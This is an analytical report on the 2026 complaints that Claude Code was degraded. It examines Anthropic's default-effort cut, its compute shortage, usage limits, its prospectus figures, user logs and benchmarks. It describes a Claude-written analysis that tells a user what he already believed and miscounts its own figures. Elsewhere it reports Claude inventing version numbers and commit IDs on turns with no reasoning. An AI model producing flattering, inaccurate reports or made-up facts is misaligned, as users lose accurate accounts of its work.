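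Anthropic's explanation does not account for some complaints. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. InfoQ mentions Reddit users who found that Claude Code was passing subtasks to Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs revealed it. Anthropic does not discuss this delegation in the postmortem.

### What users were told

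Anthropic announced the lower default in the changelog and in a dialog where users could opt out. From 5 March, Claude Code displayed the effort level in its logo and beside the progress spinner.

The announcement was still easy to overlook or misunderstand. In the changelog, Anthropic told users that medium effort "works well for most tasks" but did not mention that its tests had found a slight loss of intelligence. The entry covered only Max and Team subscribers using Opus 4.6. Yet on 7 April the company raised the default from medium to high for Enterprise customers and those using API keys, so the lower default had evidently reached more users than the entry covered.

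Some of the efforts to make the effort setting clearer were also less helpful than they sound in the postmortem. On 10 March Anthropic replaced a permanent icon for the effort level with a brief notification, although it added an indicator to the VS Code version. Anthropic counts among its responses to complaints the return of "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for a single turn, but the keyword came back in the same release that lowered the default.

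Anthropic gave no comparable notice of the other two changes. Its changelog for 26 March lists a new prompt that suggests clearing the conversation after 75 minutes away, but that day's additions and changes don't include the automatic removal of old thinking. Those for 16 April don't include the word limits. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought it "feels deceptive" to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. "Silent" therefore describes these two changes much better than the effort cut, which attracted most of the accusations.

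When Anthropic explained itself, it often did so where many customers never look. Replying to Cherny's account of the caching change, one reader found it "a little concerning" that his list of remedies began with educating users on X, since a lot of people don't use X. In early April, another reader had asked why Laurenzo's GitHub issue was closed when Cherny was acknowledging on Hacker News a possible fault in adaptive thinking. A third pointed out that new data had come in during the five hours between Cherny's two comments. Anthropic has since set up an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, and promised to post the same updates on GitHub.

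In the postmortem, Anthropic also promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might make Claude less intelligent. It reset all subscribers' usage limits the same day.

For some users the postmortem came too late. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, called it constructive but pointed out to LeadDev that it had appeared about seven weeks after the first change and only days after the last fix. Several users told Anthropic that they felt "gaslit". One of them, Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that the Claude Code team's responses had led paying customers to question the quality of their own work.

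## Whether Anthropic was short of computing capacity

The claim that Anthropic rationed Claude's reasoning assumes that the company had too few chips to serve its customers in the spring of 2026. It did, at least at the busiest hours of the day. The best evidence is Anthropic's own limits and statements. Rising GPU rental prices, which press coverage of the shortage often mentioned, are weaker evidence.

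### GPU rental prices

On the SemiAnalysis index, the one-year rental price of an H100 rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 per GPU per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Every month the firm surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and checks it against real transactions, including some that it arranged itself. The index is far better documented than Yan's, but SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it has some interest in an active market.

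A second index, from Ornn, covers the spot market, where customers rent chips by the hour without a long commitment. The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported in April that the index had risen 48% in about two months. Spot prices usually move more sharply than contract prices because they apply to whatever capacity is left over. The two indices cover different contracts and periods, so the gap between 38% and 48% means little, but both show the market tightening quickly.

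Neither index measures how many chips Anthropic had. According to SemiAnalysis, the big AI companies mostly sign four- or five-year contracts for very large clusters. A company that has already agreed a price for its chips doesn't pay more for them when the one-year price rises. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). An H100 index doesn't cover any of these.

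The rental market matters more to a company that outgrows its long-term contracts. SemiAnalysis reported that AI companies were also renting on shorter terms to supplement their own clusters, and that there was very little to rent. Half the providers it asked could not supply even 64 H100 or H200 chips. Rental prices therefore show how hard it would have been for Anthropic to fix a shortage quickly, but not whether it had one.

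In May the research group Epoch AI tried to estimate supply and demand for the whole industry in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It found that the world's capacity to run models of a given size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand were growing about tenfold. It also calculated that if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model, they could generate about 20 billion output tokens a second with requests of 8,000 input tokens. That would be more than enough for all the world's AI traffic. With requests of 128,000 tokens, they could generate only 500 million.

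Coding agents send very long requests, so a company whose growth comes from them can run short of computing capacity while the industry has spare chips. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, which omits the savings from prompt caching and probably overstates the load from a tool like Claude Code. It also called its estimates highly uncertain.

### Limits, outages and the Pro plan test

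The peak-hour limits that Anthropic announced on 26 March applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Team or Enterprise customers, according to VentureBeat. Thariq Shihipar expected about 7% of users, particularly those on Pro, to hit limits they would not have hit before, even after efficiency improvements offset part of the effect.

The peak period, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, runs from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York, when much of Europe is also at work. Weekly limits stayed the same, so subscribers could move heavy jobs to the evening without losing any of their usage. A company can run short of computing capacity at its busiest hour even if some of its chips are idle at night. Anthropic seems to have had this kind of shortage, and its remedy applied only during peak hours. It told VentureBeat that the same hours applied to everyone and that it did not adjust the limits for individual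 users.

Outages are weaker evidence of a capacity shortage. Nolan described a series of outages during a surge in usage, and The Decoder reported 98.95% availability for Anthropic's API. That would mean about seven and a half hours of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with about 43 minutes for a service that met the common industry target of 99.9%. Overloaded servers can cause outages, but so can faulty software updates, and the availability figure doesn't show which caused the downtime.

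Some users also saw a change in the prompt cache as a hidden cut. The GitHub user seanGSISG analysed nearly 120,000 API calls from two machines and concluded that in early March Claude Code had started keeping cached text for five minutes instead of an hour. Long sessions then had to rebuild the cache more often, which used up more of the user's allowance. Jarred Sumner replied for Anthropic that the company had deliberately made a change on 6 March, and that the one-hour cache is not always cheaper because writing to it costs more. Boris Cherny added that Claude Code kept the shorter cache for requests it rarely returns to, such as those from subagents, which handle parts of a job for Claude.

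Shortening the cache would have been an odd way to save compute, because it frees some memory but causes more cache misses. If seanGSISG was right about the effect on long sessions, Anthropic increased its own computing load in the same month it began rationing.

In the week of 20 April, some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page saw that the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. The company's head of growth later called this a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and said that usage had "changed fundamentally" since Anthropic designed its plans. A test that small saves almost no compute, but it shows how many people would pay for a more expensive plan. Anthropic would want to know that even with plenty of chips, because heavy users on a flat fee can cost more than they pay. Nolan also cited a report by The Information that Anthropic had moved its enterprise customers to usage-based pricing,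 which one analyst estimated could triple heavy users' bills. Both changes could be explained by a shortage of chips or by prices set before people began running coding agents all day.

### Demand beyond the plan

Anthropic told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". This admission is persuasive because it went against the company's interest. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public, and its competitors were already telling people that it lacked compute. The mention of peak hours also matches the limits of 26 March.

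Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and seen about eightyfold, Gergely Orosz reported, which helps to explain the shortage. Amodei did not specify the period, but he probably meant an annual rate. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and at more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Revenue therefore nearly tripled in a quarter, and tripling every quarter would produce 81-fold growth in a year.

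The tenfold annual growth Anthropic had planned for is about 1.8-fold per quarter, while eightyfold annual growth is about threefold. Demand would therefore be 1.7 times the planned level after one quarter and 2.8 times after two. The company could not easily have rented the difference, since SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Revenue is only a rough guide to the compute a company needs, because prices and efficiency also change. The explanation is flattering to Anthropic because it blames the shortage on success, but the revenue figures support it.

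In an internal memo first reported by CNBC, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" and said the company was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" than its competitors, according to Nolan. The memo is poor evidence on its own, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same developers and wanted its own staff to feel confident. Other evidence supports part of it. Nolan noted that Anthropic had announced fewer multibillion-dollar data centre deals than OpenAI, and Amodei later conceded that Anthropic had planned for much less growth than it got.

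It is harder to say whether this was a misstep. If Anthropic had bought enough compute for eightyfold growth and demand had grown only tenfold, it would have been paying for a huge number of idle chips. The parts of the memo that Nolan quotes also contain no inside knowledge of how Anthropic set Claude's effort level.

Most of this evidence dates from late March onwards, but Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, and there is less evidence that it was short of capacity by then. SemiAnalysis reported that customers took up most of the spare GPUs on the rental market in January and February. Similarweb, a traffic analysis firm cited by Nolan, counted 20 million monthly users of the Claude app by the end of February. So demand was climbing, and Anthropic would have had difficulty renting more chips. But it announced no new limits for three weeks after lowering the default, and it may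 have run short only during March.

### New capacity and looser limits

Anthropic's largest deals of the spring did little for its customers at the time. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, from the analyst firm Futurum, lists up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw. By SemiAnalysis' conversion, 100 megawatts can run about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so ten gigawatts could run about 4.8 million. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips worldwide at the end of 2025. Anthropic will mostly use other chips, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. In late April the company told Fortune that the expanded deals with Amazon and Google would bring significant new capacity "in the coming months".

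The May agreement with SpaceX added capacity faster because Colossus 1 was already running. Orosz quotes SpaceX's announcement that Anthropic would use the data centre to "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers". Anthropic had tightened these subscribers' limits in March and loosened them alongside the deal.

Anthropic paid heavily to get the capacity quickly. Citing SpaceX's prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. According to Forlini, Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX up to October, and together they could be worth $120.5 billion.

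Limits kept changing after May. paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, a post on a personal blog about software, follows the weekly limits through Anthropic's announcements. If the standard weekly limit in the spring is 100, the changes look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Code's limits | Weekly limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Five-hour limits run out faster at peak hours on Free, Pro and Max | 100 |
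| Early May | Five-hour limits double on paid plans; the peak-hour reduction ends for Pro and Max | 100 |
| 13 May | Temporary increase of 50% | 150 |
| 14 September | Permanent increase of 25% over the old standard | 125 |

Anthropic said the temporary increase would end on 13 July, then extended it three times. When it announced the permanent limit in August, it led with the 25% rise and added in a second post that this was 17% less than subscribers were getting at the time. Both figures are correct, because the permanent limit was 125% of the original and the temporary limit was 150%. In July the company had also metered subscribers' use of Fable 5, one of its newer models, but reversed this within two weeks.

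The tighter weekly limits in September don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had less spare capacity than in May. On a flat-fee plan, paddo argues, the limit is effectively the price. One customer on Hacker News paid $800 a month for several Max accounts and estimated that they provided about $12,000 worth of tokens at API prices. A gap that wide gave Anthropic a reason to lower the limit even if it had spare chips. The peak-hour limits are better evidence of a shortage because Anthropic announced them as a response to demand and confined them to the busiest hours.

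### What the prospectus adds

On 26 October Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus required before a company sells shares to the public in the United States. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it has good reason to be frank about its weaknesses. According to Forlini, Anthropic told investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main suppliers, might put their own needs first.

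Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. So the shortage that subscribers noticed in the spring depended partly on how Anthropic chose to use the compute it had. If research took 60% and customers 30%, for example, moving a tenth of the research compute to customers would have given them a fifth more capacity.

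That would have slowed Anthropic's work on its next models, and not every chip suits both jobs equally well. The figures cover six months and don't show the split in March. They make it plausible that research competed with customers for chips, as some users suspected when Anthropic announced Mythos, but they don't show that the company took any from Claude Code.

Anthropic updated the prospectus on 2 November with its third-quarter results. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives enough figures to work out the earlier quarters. The first-quarter compute expense below is Downing's half-year total minus the second-quarter expense, so it is accurate only if both sources count the same costs.

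| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute expense | Compute per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.3 billion | about 71 cents |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold, but its spending on compute grew only about 1.7-fold. Having too few chips to serve a rush of customers could explain the difference, but so could raising prices or learning to run its models more cheaply. Anthropic says its efficiency did improve.

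In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute on contracts of several years. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million a quarter earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to this compute and to $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. Its revenue was also growing more slowly by then (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A company doesn't normally pay a large premium for something it already has enough of, so Anthropic was probably still short of long-term capacity in the summer. By then, though, it was relying more on buying compute and less on restricting customers to keep up with demand.

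Anthropic has since made far larger commitments. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites the amendment of 10 November for a total of $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of the end of September. Other reports give different totals because they count different obligations at different dates. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the amendment, following a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

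In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, distinguishes capacity that a company has under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a grid connection. If a data centre is late, he says, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere. The company had already limited usage in March and paid extra for compute in the third quarter.

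Analysts disagree about whether financing could become the next obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to hold back its growth in the near term. Cape Fear Advisors is more worried about the suppliers, some of which have to borrow before they can build. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or come with a right to cancel. Nearly all of that amount falls due after September 2027. Anthropic could therefore run short again even though it has signed for far more compute than it uses today.

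Anthropic's usage limits and its statement to Fortune show that it was short of compute at peak hours in the spring of 2026 and openly rationed usage. Nothing in its limits, contracts or accounts shows that it also rationed reasoning.

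## Whether Claude reasoned less, and whether server load mattered

The most cited evidence for a cut in Claude's reasoning came from one set of logs. Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director, filed an analysis of them on GitHub on 2 April, and the programmer Ben Vanik posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Vanik describes the data as his own and had Claude write the report. The report covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April, with 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls.

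In these logs, Claude's thinking blocks became much shorter, and it read fewer files before editing. But most of the change happened in February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort, and Claude's thinking was no shorter during the hours that Anthropic said had the highest demand.

### Measuring thinking that Claude Code had hidden

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's machine. Until 4 March, every block of thinking in Vanik's transcripts contained readable text. Anthropic then hid the text in stages: 1.5% of blocks on 5 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. Each hidden block still had a signature, a long coded string that Claude Code sends back to Anthropic with the rest of the conversation.

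In the 7,146 blocks with both text and a signature, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Vanik could therefore estimate the length of hidden thinking from its signature's length. His figures imply about 38 characters of thinking per 100 characters of signature, so a 1,560-character signature corresponds to an estimated 589 characters of thinking.

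The readable text was probably itself a summary, since bcherny wrote that hiding it meant Anthropic didn't have to produce thinking summaries. If so, the character counts are too low, but the percentage changes should still be roughly right unless Anthropic changed how it generates signatures.

By this measure, the median block was about 2,200 characters long between 30 January and 8 February. It fell to 720 by late February and 560 in the first five days of March, and was about 600 from 12 March onwards.

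Boris Cherny replied that Anthropic had only hidden the thinking, not reduced it. That doesn't explain the February result, because Claude Code was still showing all the text then, and Vanik used signatures to account for hidden blocks. But Cherny's reply fits the data better than the report's summary, which says that hiding the thinking "correlates precisely" with a loss of quality. The median had already fallen by about 75% before Anthropic hid anything, and it barely changed afterwards.

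Hiding the text of Claude's thinking could still have made the results worse. One developer in the Hacker News discussion under bcherny's reply had programs that searched this text for words such as "pragmatic" and interrupted Claude with a correction. Another stopped Claude by hand whenever its thinking went in the wrong direction. Neither could correct Claude as well once the text was hidden, even if Claude was thinking as much as before.

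### Most of the fall came in February

Claude's behaviour changed along with its thinking. It made 6.6 file reads per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Visible reversals such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" rose from 8.2 to 21 per thousand tool calls. Vanik also interrupted Claude more than six times as often as before.

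The weekly figures from benvanik help to date the decline in reading:

| Week beginning | File reads per edit | Change to Claude or Claude Code that week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January (data from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | Release of Opus 4.6 |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking by default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort by default |
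| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Start of the bug that cleared earlier thinking |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Cherny dated both the launch of Opus 4.6 and the move to adaptive thinking to 9 February, but according to the guide site claudefa.st, the model came out on 5 February. Vanik's baseline for thinking, which ends on 8 February, therefore includes six days before the launch and four after it. If he switched to the new model promptly, he was partly comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6.

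A new model alone can change these measures considerably. *Opus 4.5 → 4.6* (Christie, 2026) compared the two models across 2,837 Claude Code tasks from a single user. Opus 4.6 generated 2.5 times as many output tokens per task and made 44% more tool calls. These figures don't suggest that the new model did less work, though they don't separate thinking from other output.

A shorter typical block doesn't necessarily mean less thinking either. With adaptive thinking, Opus 4.6 can reason between tool calls, so it may write several short blocks where an earlier model would have written one long one. If Claude replaces one block of 2,200 characters with four of 600, the total rises to 2,400 while the median falls by 73%.

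Vanik doesn't report the total thinking per task, but his tables allow a rough estimate of how often Claude thought. Up to 7 March there was about one block of thinking for every 20 tool calls, and after that about one for every nine. The median block was only slightly shorter in the later period. If the logs recorded blocks in the same way throughout, Claude did more thinking per tool call in the weeks that Vanik calls degraded than in the five weeks before them. But a turn on which Claude doesn't think leaves no block, so the median block length excludes the worst cases.

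The baseline also rests on little data. Vanik reports 72 edits to unread files in his first period, or 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 for 8 to 23 March. He can't extend the baseline further back because Claude had deleted most of his January logs.

The logs show no effect from the lower default effort. More than 90% of the fall in median thinking had happened by late February, and the median was slightly higher after 12 March than at the start of the month. According to the blog essay *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Laurenzo told Cherny that her team had been using max effort for some time, so the lower default would not have applied to them.

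Claude almost certainly reasoned less from 4 March for customers who used the default, since a lower effort level is meant to reduce reasoning. Teng Yan, the newsletter writer IBTimes UK relied on, cited the AMD logs as evidence of this change, but the logs don't support that claim.

### More agents, and a report written by Claude

Vanik also changed how he worked in March. In February he had run one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March he ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. The project with the most requests in March was Bureau, a system for coordinating many agents, which was not part of the February work he describes. An agent writing new software has fewer existing files to read than one repairing an old compiler, so the change in tasks could have lowered the number of reads per edit.

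About 26% of the March requests came from subagents, and Claude Code may have given some of that work to the smaller Haiku model, as Reddit users cited by InfoQ complained. Vanik doesn't separate his results by model, so any work by Haiku would affect the averages even if Opus behaved as before. But his usage grew in March, too late to explain the February decline, when he was running only a few sessions. The new model and adaptive thinking are better explanations for that decline.

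On Hacker News, Vanik, posting as noxa, accused Anthropic of making thinking "variable by load" on its subscription plans. He said that with max effort on and adaptive thinking off, Claude had been thinking at about a tenth of its former depth nearly around the clock. If he had used those settings throughout, neither of the changes Cherny named could explain the decline, and a hidden cut in thinking would be more plausible.

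But Vanik doesn't say when he chose his settings, and they were easy to get wrong. llmx-tech describes a bug that silently lowered a saved "max" setting when the user opened the effort menu. Another commenter pointed out that, according to Anthropic's documentation, when adaptive thinking is off, a fixed budget controls reasoning instead of the effort setting. Vanik's "tenth" also doesn't match his own analysis, in which 600 characters is more than a quarter of 2,200.

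A reader asked him whether he had run the same prompts through both a subscription and the API. That would have been a much more direct test, but he had not published one.

The most striking number in the report, a count of how often a script fired, is also the weakest evidence. Vanik wrote the script to stop Claude from ending its turn if its message contains any of more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" or "known limitation". According to the report, it fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then. But the report also says that the script was unnecessary in the good period and that he added each phrase after a particular incident. He probably didn't write it until about 8 March, in which case it couldn't have fired earlier. A fair comparison would require searching the February transcripts for the same phrases, and the report doesn't say that he did this.

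Some of the phrases aren't signs of poor work either. The script flags Claude for calling a fault "pre-existing", even if the fault was there before Claude started. One commenter said Claude had correctly identified several such faults in his projects.

Claude wrote the report for a user who had already made up his mind, and it has errors that a careful reader would have caught. The report gives a total of 173 stop-phrase violations, but its categories add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176. Claude also reads a lot into small changes, describing a drop in Vanik's use of "please" from 0.25 to 0.13 per thousand words as a "politeness collapse". These mistakes don't make the counts of reads and edits wrong, but they are a good reason to trust those counts more than Claude's explanations of them.

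### Turns with no thinking at all

The five transcripts that Cherny (bcherny) read in early April are better evidence that Claude sometimes reasoned too little. He found that Claude invented facts on turns with no reasoning, even at high effort. Claude can't work out a version number or the last characters of a Git commit identifier by reasoning, but a little reasoning might have led it to look them up.

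This is a plausible fault in adaptive thinking. The model has to estimate how hard a step is before working on it, and a step that looks routine may depend on a fact the model doesn't have. If it underestimates the difficulty, it will write whatever seems likely. Restoring high effort on 7 April would not have fixed this, because these sessions were already at high effort.

Five sessions that a user picked because they went wrong can't show how common the fault was. Claude is supposed to skip thinking on easy steps, and it presumably gets most of them right. To find out whether adaptive thinking made Claude worse overall, Anthropic would have to compare the error rates of turns with and without thinking, before and after 9 February. Anthropic's postmortem includes no such comparison and does not list under-allocated thinking among its three causes. Anthropic may have decided that the fault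 was rare or left out a fourth cause.

The user who had supplied the transcripts then turned adaptive thinking off, and soon posted three more bad sessions. In one, Claude corrected itself repeatedly before finding the answer, and in another it guessed before doing any research. The user concluded that turning off adaptive thinking wasn't the solution. The workaround removed one limit on Claude's thinking, but Opus 4.6 can't reason between tool calls when it has a fixed budget.

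Some of the complaints came from people who didn't use Claude Code. A developer in the thread under bcherny's first reply had used a different harness, pi.dev, since December with hardly any changes to it, and said Claude models had become "unusable" in the past month. Another had noticed the same habits in Opus 4.6 through GitHub's Copilot. A fault confined to Claude Code's settings would not easily explain these reports, but a change on Anthropic's servers would. Harder tasks or higher expectations would also explain them, and neither developer offered any measurements.

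Cherny's account of the missing thinking does not involve server load. According to Anthropic, how much the model thinks under adaptive thinking depends on the request and the conversation so far. If load also affected the amount of thinking, that amount should follow a daily pattern.

### Thinking by time of day

benvanik tested for one. Some users suspected that Claude was worst during American business hours, so Claude sorted the thinking blocks by the hour in which it had written them. Up to 7 March the median was 553 characters between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time and 607 between 6 p.m. and 5 a.m., a small difference in the direction the users expected. From 8 March the difference was larger and in the other direction: 589 characters in working hours and 485 outside them.

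These two windows are a poor fit for Anthropic's declared peak of 5 to 11 a.m. on weekdays, since the blocks from 6 to 9 a.m. are in neither. The figures for individual hours after 8 March make a better test:

| Hour beginning (Pacific) | Blocks | Estimated median thinking, in characters | In Anthropic's declared peak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 a.m. | 13 | 3,281 | No |
| 6 a.m. | 50 | 1,704 | Yes |
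| 7 a.m. | 344 | 441 | Yes |
| 8 a.m. | 586 | 647 | Yes |
| 9 a.m. | 678 | 598 | Yes |
| 10 a.m. | 654 | 538 | Yes |
| 5 p.m. | 664 | 423 | No |
| 7 p.m. | 1,031 | 373 | No |
| 9 p.m. | 1,199 | 411 | No |
| 11 p.m. | 532 | 988 | No |

The three lowest medians are all in the late afternoon and evening, at least six hours after the declared peak. The report calls 5 p.m. the worst hour, although its figures for 7 and 9 p.m. are lower.

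The hourly medians, weighted by number of blocks, average about 569 characters both during the declared peak and outside it. This leaves out 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., which have very few blocks. Vanik labels his hours as standard time, but the clocks went forward on 8 March, so the whole table may be an hour out. Moving the peak window by an hour gives 582 characters inside it and 567 outside, still almost no difference.

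The report still concludes that Anthropic was adjusting thinking to load, because the hourly median signatures had become more uneven. The longest was 2.6 times the shortest before 8 March and 8.8 times the shortest afterwards. But the 8.8 ratio depends entirely on the 13 blocks from 1 a.m. Without 1 and 6 a.m., the ratio is 2.6, the same as before 8 March.

The evening dip is real in that it is based on thousands of blocks. The report attributes it to a shortage of GPUs, since Americans use the internet most in the evening. But home internet traffic is mostly video, so it is a poor guide to the load on a coding tool. Vanik's own agents also produced the most blocks in the evening. He may have been running more routine work or more subagents then, and either would shorten the typical block.

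This record comes from one user, so it can't rule out throttling of other customers. It also mixes weekdays with weekends, when Anthropic declared no peak. But it is the only direct test of the theory that Anthropic cut Claude's thinking when its servers were busy, and the result contradicts the theory. A reduction that applied equally at all hours would not show up in this record, but that would be a policy change rather than a response to load.

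One complaint under Cherny's reply suggests the same thing. At about 3 a.m. UTC, or 8 p.m. Pacific, a developer using Opus 4.6 at max effort asked Claude for improvements to a website generator. He called that time "as far away from peak hours as it gets". Claude thought for more than half an hour and still produced a clumsy design.

### Benchmarks and daily tracking

A benchmark can avoid the main weakness of Vanik's logs by giving the model the same tasks each time, but the most widely shared benchmark result of the dispute did not use the same set of tasks for both scores. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. BridgeMind called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model.

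VentureBeat reported that Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. The 15-point drop therefore compares two different tests. By Calcraft's figures, the score on the six tasks in both runs went from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change seemed to come from one task that BridgeMind had run only once. With six tasks, each is worth nearly 17 percentage points, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. Calcraft's 87.6% doesn't match BridgeMind's 83.3% for what should be the same run, so they may have calculated the scores differently.

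The company Marginlab had been running a more careful test since before the dispute. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab ran the latest release of Claude Code each day on a fixed selection from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of realistic software tasks. It started the tracker because Anthropic had confirmed in 2025 that faults were making Claude worse.

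The tracker ran only 50 tasks a day, so chance could change its daily pass rate a lot. If the model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 14 points for a pass rate near 50% on 50 tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds for a significant change as 13.8% for one day (50 tasks), 4.8% for one week (350 tasks) and 2.3% for four weeks (1,400 tasks).

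StanAngeloff reported in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal" on 6 April, four days after Laurenzo filed the analysis. In late January, before Opus 4.6 came out, qwesr123 noted in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. If Claude's performance had fallen much more than that in March, at least on tasks of this kind, the tracker would probably have shown it.

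In January the tracker's maker had said that it ran on a $200-a-month subscription, the kind of plan on which people suspected a cut in reasoning. A commenter replying to StanAngeloff assumed instead that the maker paid per token, and objected that Anthropic would have no reason to save money on the tracker. The same commenter suggested that Anthropic could recognise the benchmark and give it full thinking, as some internet providers are said to speed up a connection during a speed test. That is possible, but nobody produced evidence of it, and it would explain away any good result.

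A more serious limitation is that the tracker counted only whether Claude completed a task. Claude can recover from a poor step, so it may pass the final tests after backtracking that would frustrate a person watching. *The Claude Code Nerf* makes this argument and notes that Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults. According to Anthropic's postmortem, its evaluations initially missed the 2026 faults too.

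The tracker was also badly suited to detecting two of Anthropic's three changes. It would miss the caching bug unless it left a session idle for over an hour. The word limits lasted about four days, or 200 tasks. The margin of error for that many tasks is nearly seven points, and Anthropic measured the limits' effect at 3%. Medium effort lasted long enough for the tracker to detect it, and the "Nominal" status in April fits Anthropic's finding that medium effort made Claude only slightly less intelligent on most tasks.

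A second, longer record, Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, puts the typical pass rate at about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Brown credits the improvement to the model, but Claude Code also ran Opus 4.7 at xhigh effort by default, a level that Opus 4.6 didn't have. Both rates come from the first two weeks after each model's release, so the Opus 4.6 figure dates from February and can't show how the model performed in March.

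Brown did find a significant drop in Opus 4.7, to about 52%, after roughly a month of steady results. The drop would fall in the second half of May, after Anthropic had obtained new capacity from SpaceX and loosened its limits. Brown suggests that the cause was a change in the precision of the model's arithmetic, a routing change or load, but gives no evidence for one over another. Brown also sells a service that lets customers switch models when one gets worse.

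## Why the default was lowered: delay, token use or capacity

Anthropic made medium effort the default on 4 March. The company said that high effort kept some users waiting too long and used too many tokens, while critics suspected a shortage of chips. Vanik's logs can't be used to determine the reason, because they record only how Claude behaved. The explanations are also hard to separate because reduced thinking shortens the wait, uses less of a subscriber's allowance and frees GPU time. The order in which Anthropic later restored high effort is better evidence of its motives than these savings are.

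### GPU time and waiting

In its study of the industry's capacity, Epoch AI describes how servers process a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. During decoding, they generate the output, including any thinking, one token at a time. At every step, they have to read the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI's example is the open model Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up about 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Even at the rack's theoretical top speed, reading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

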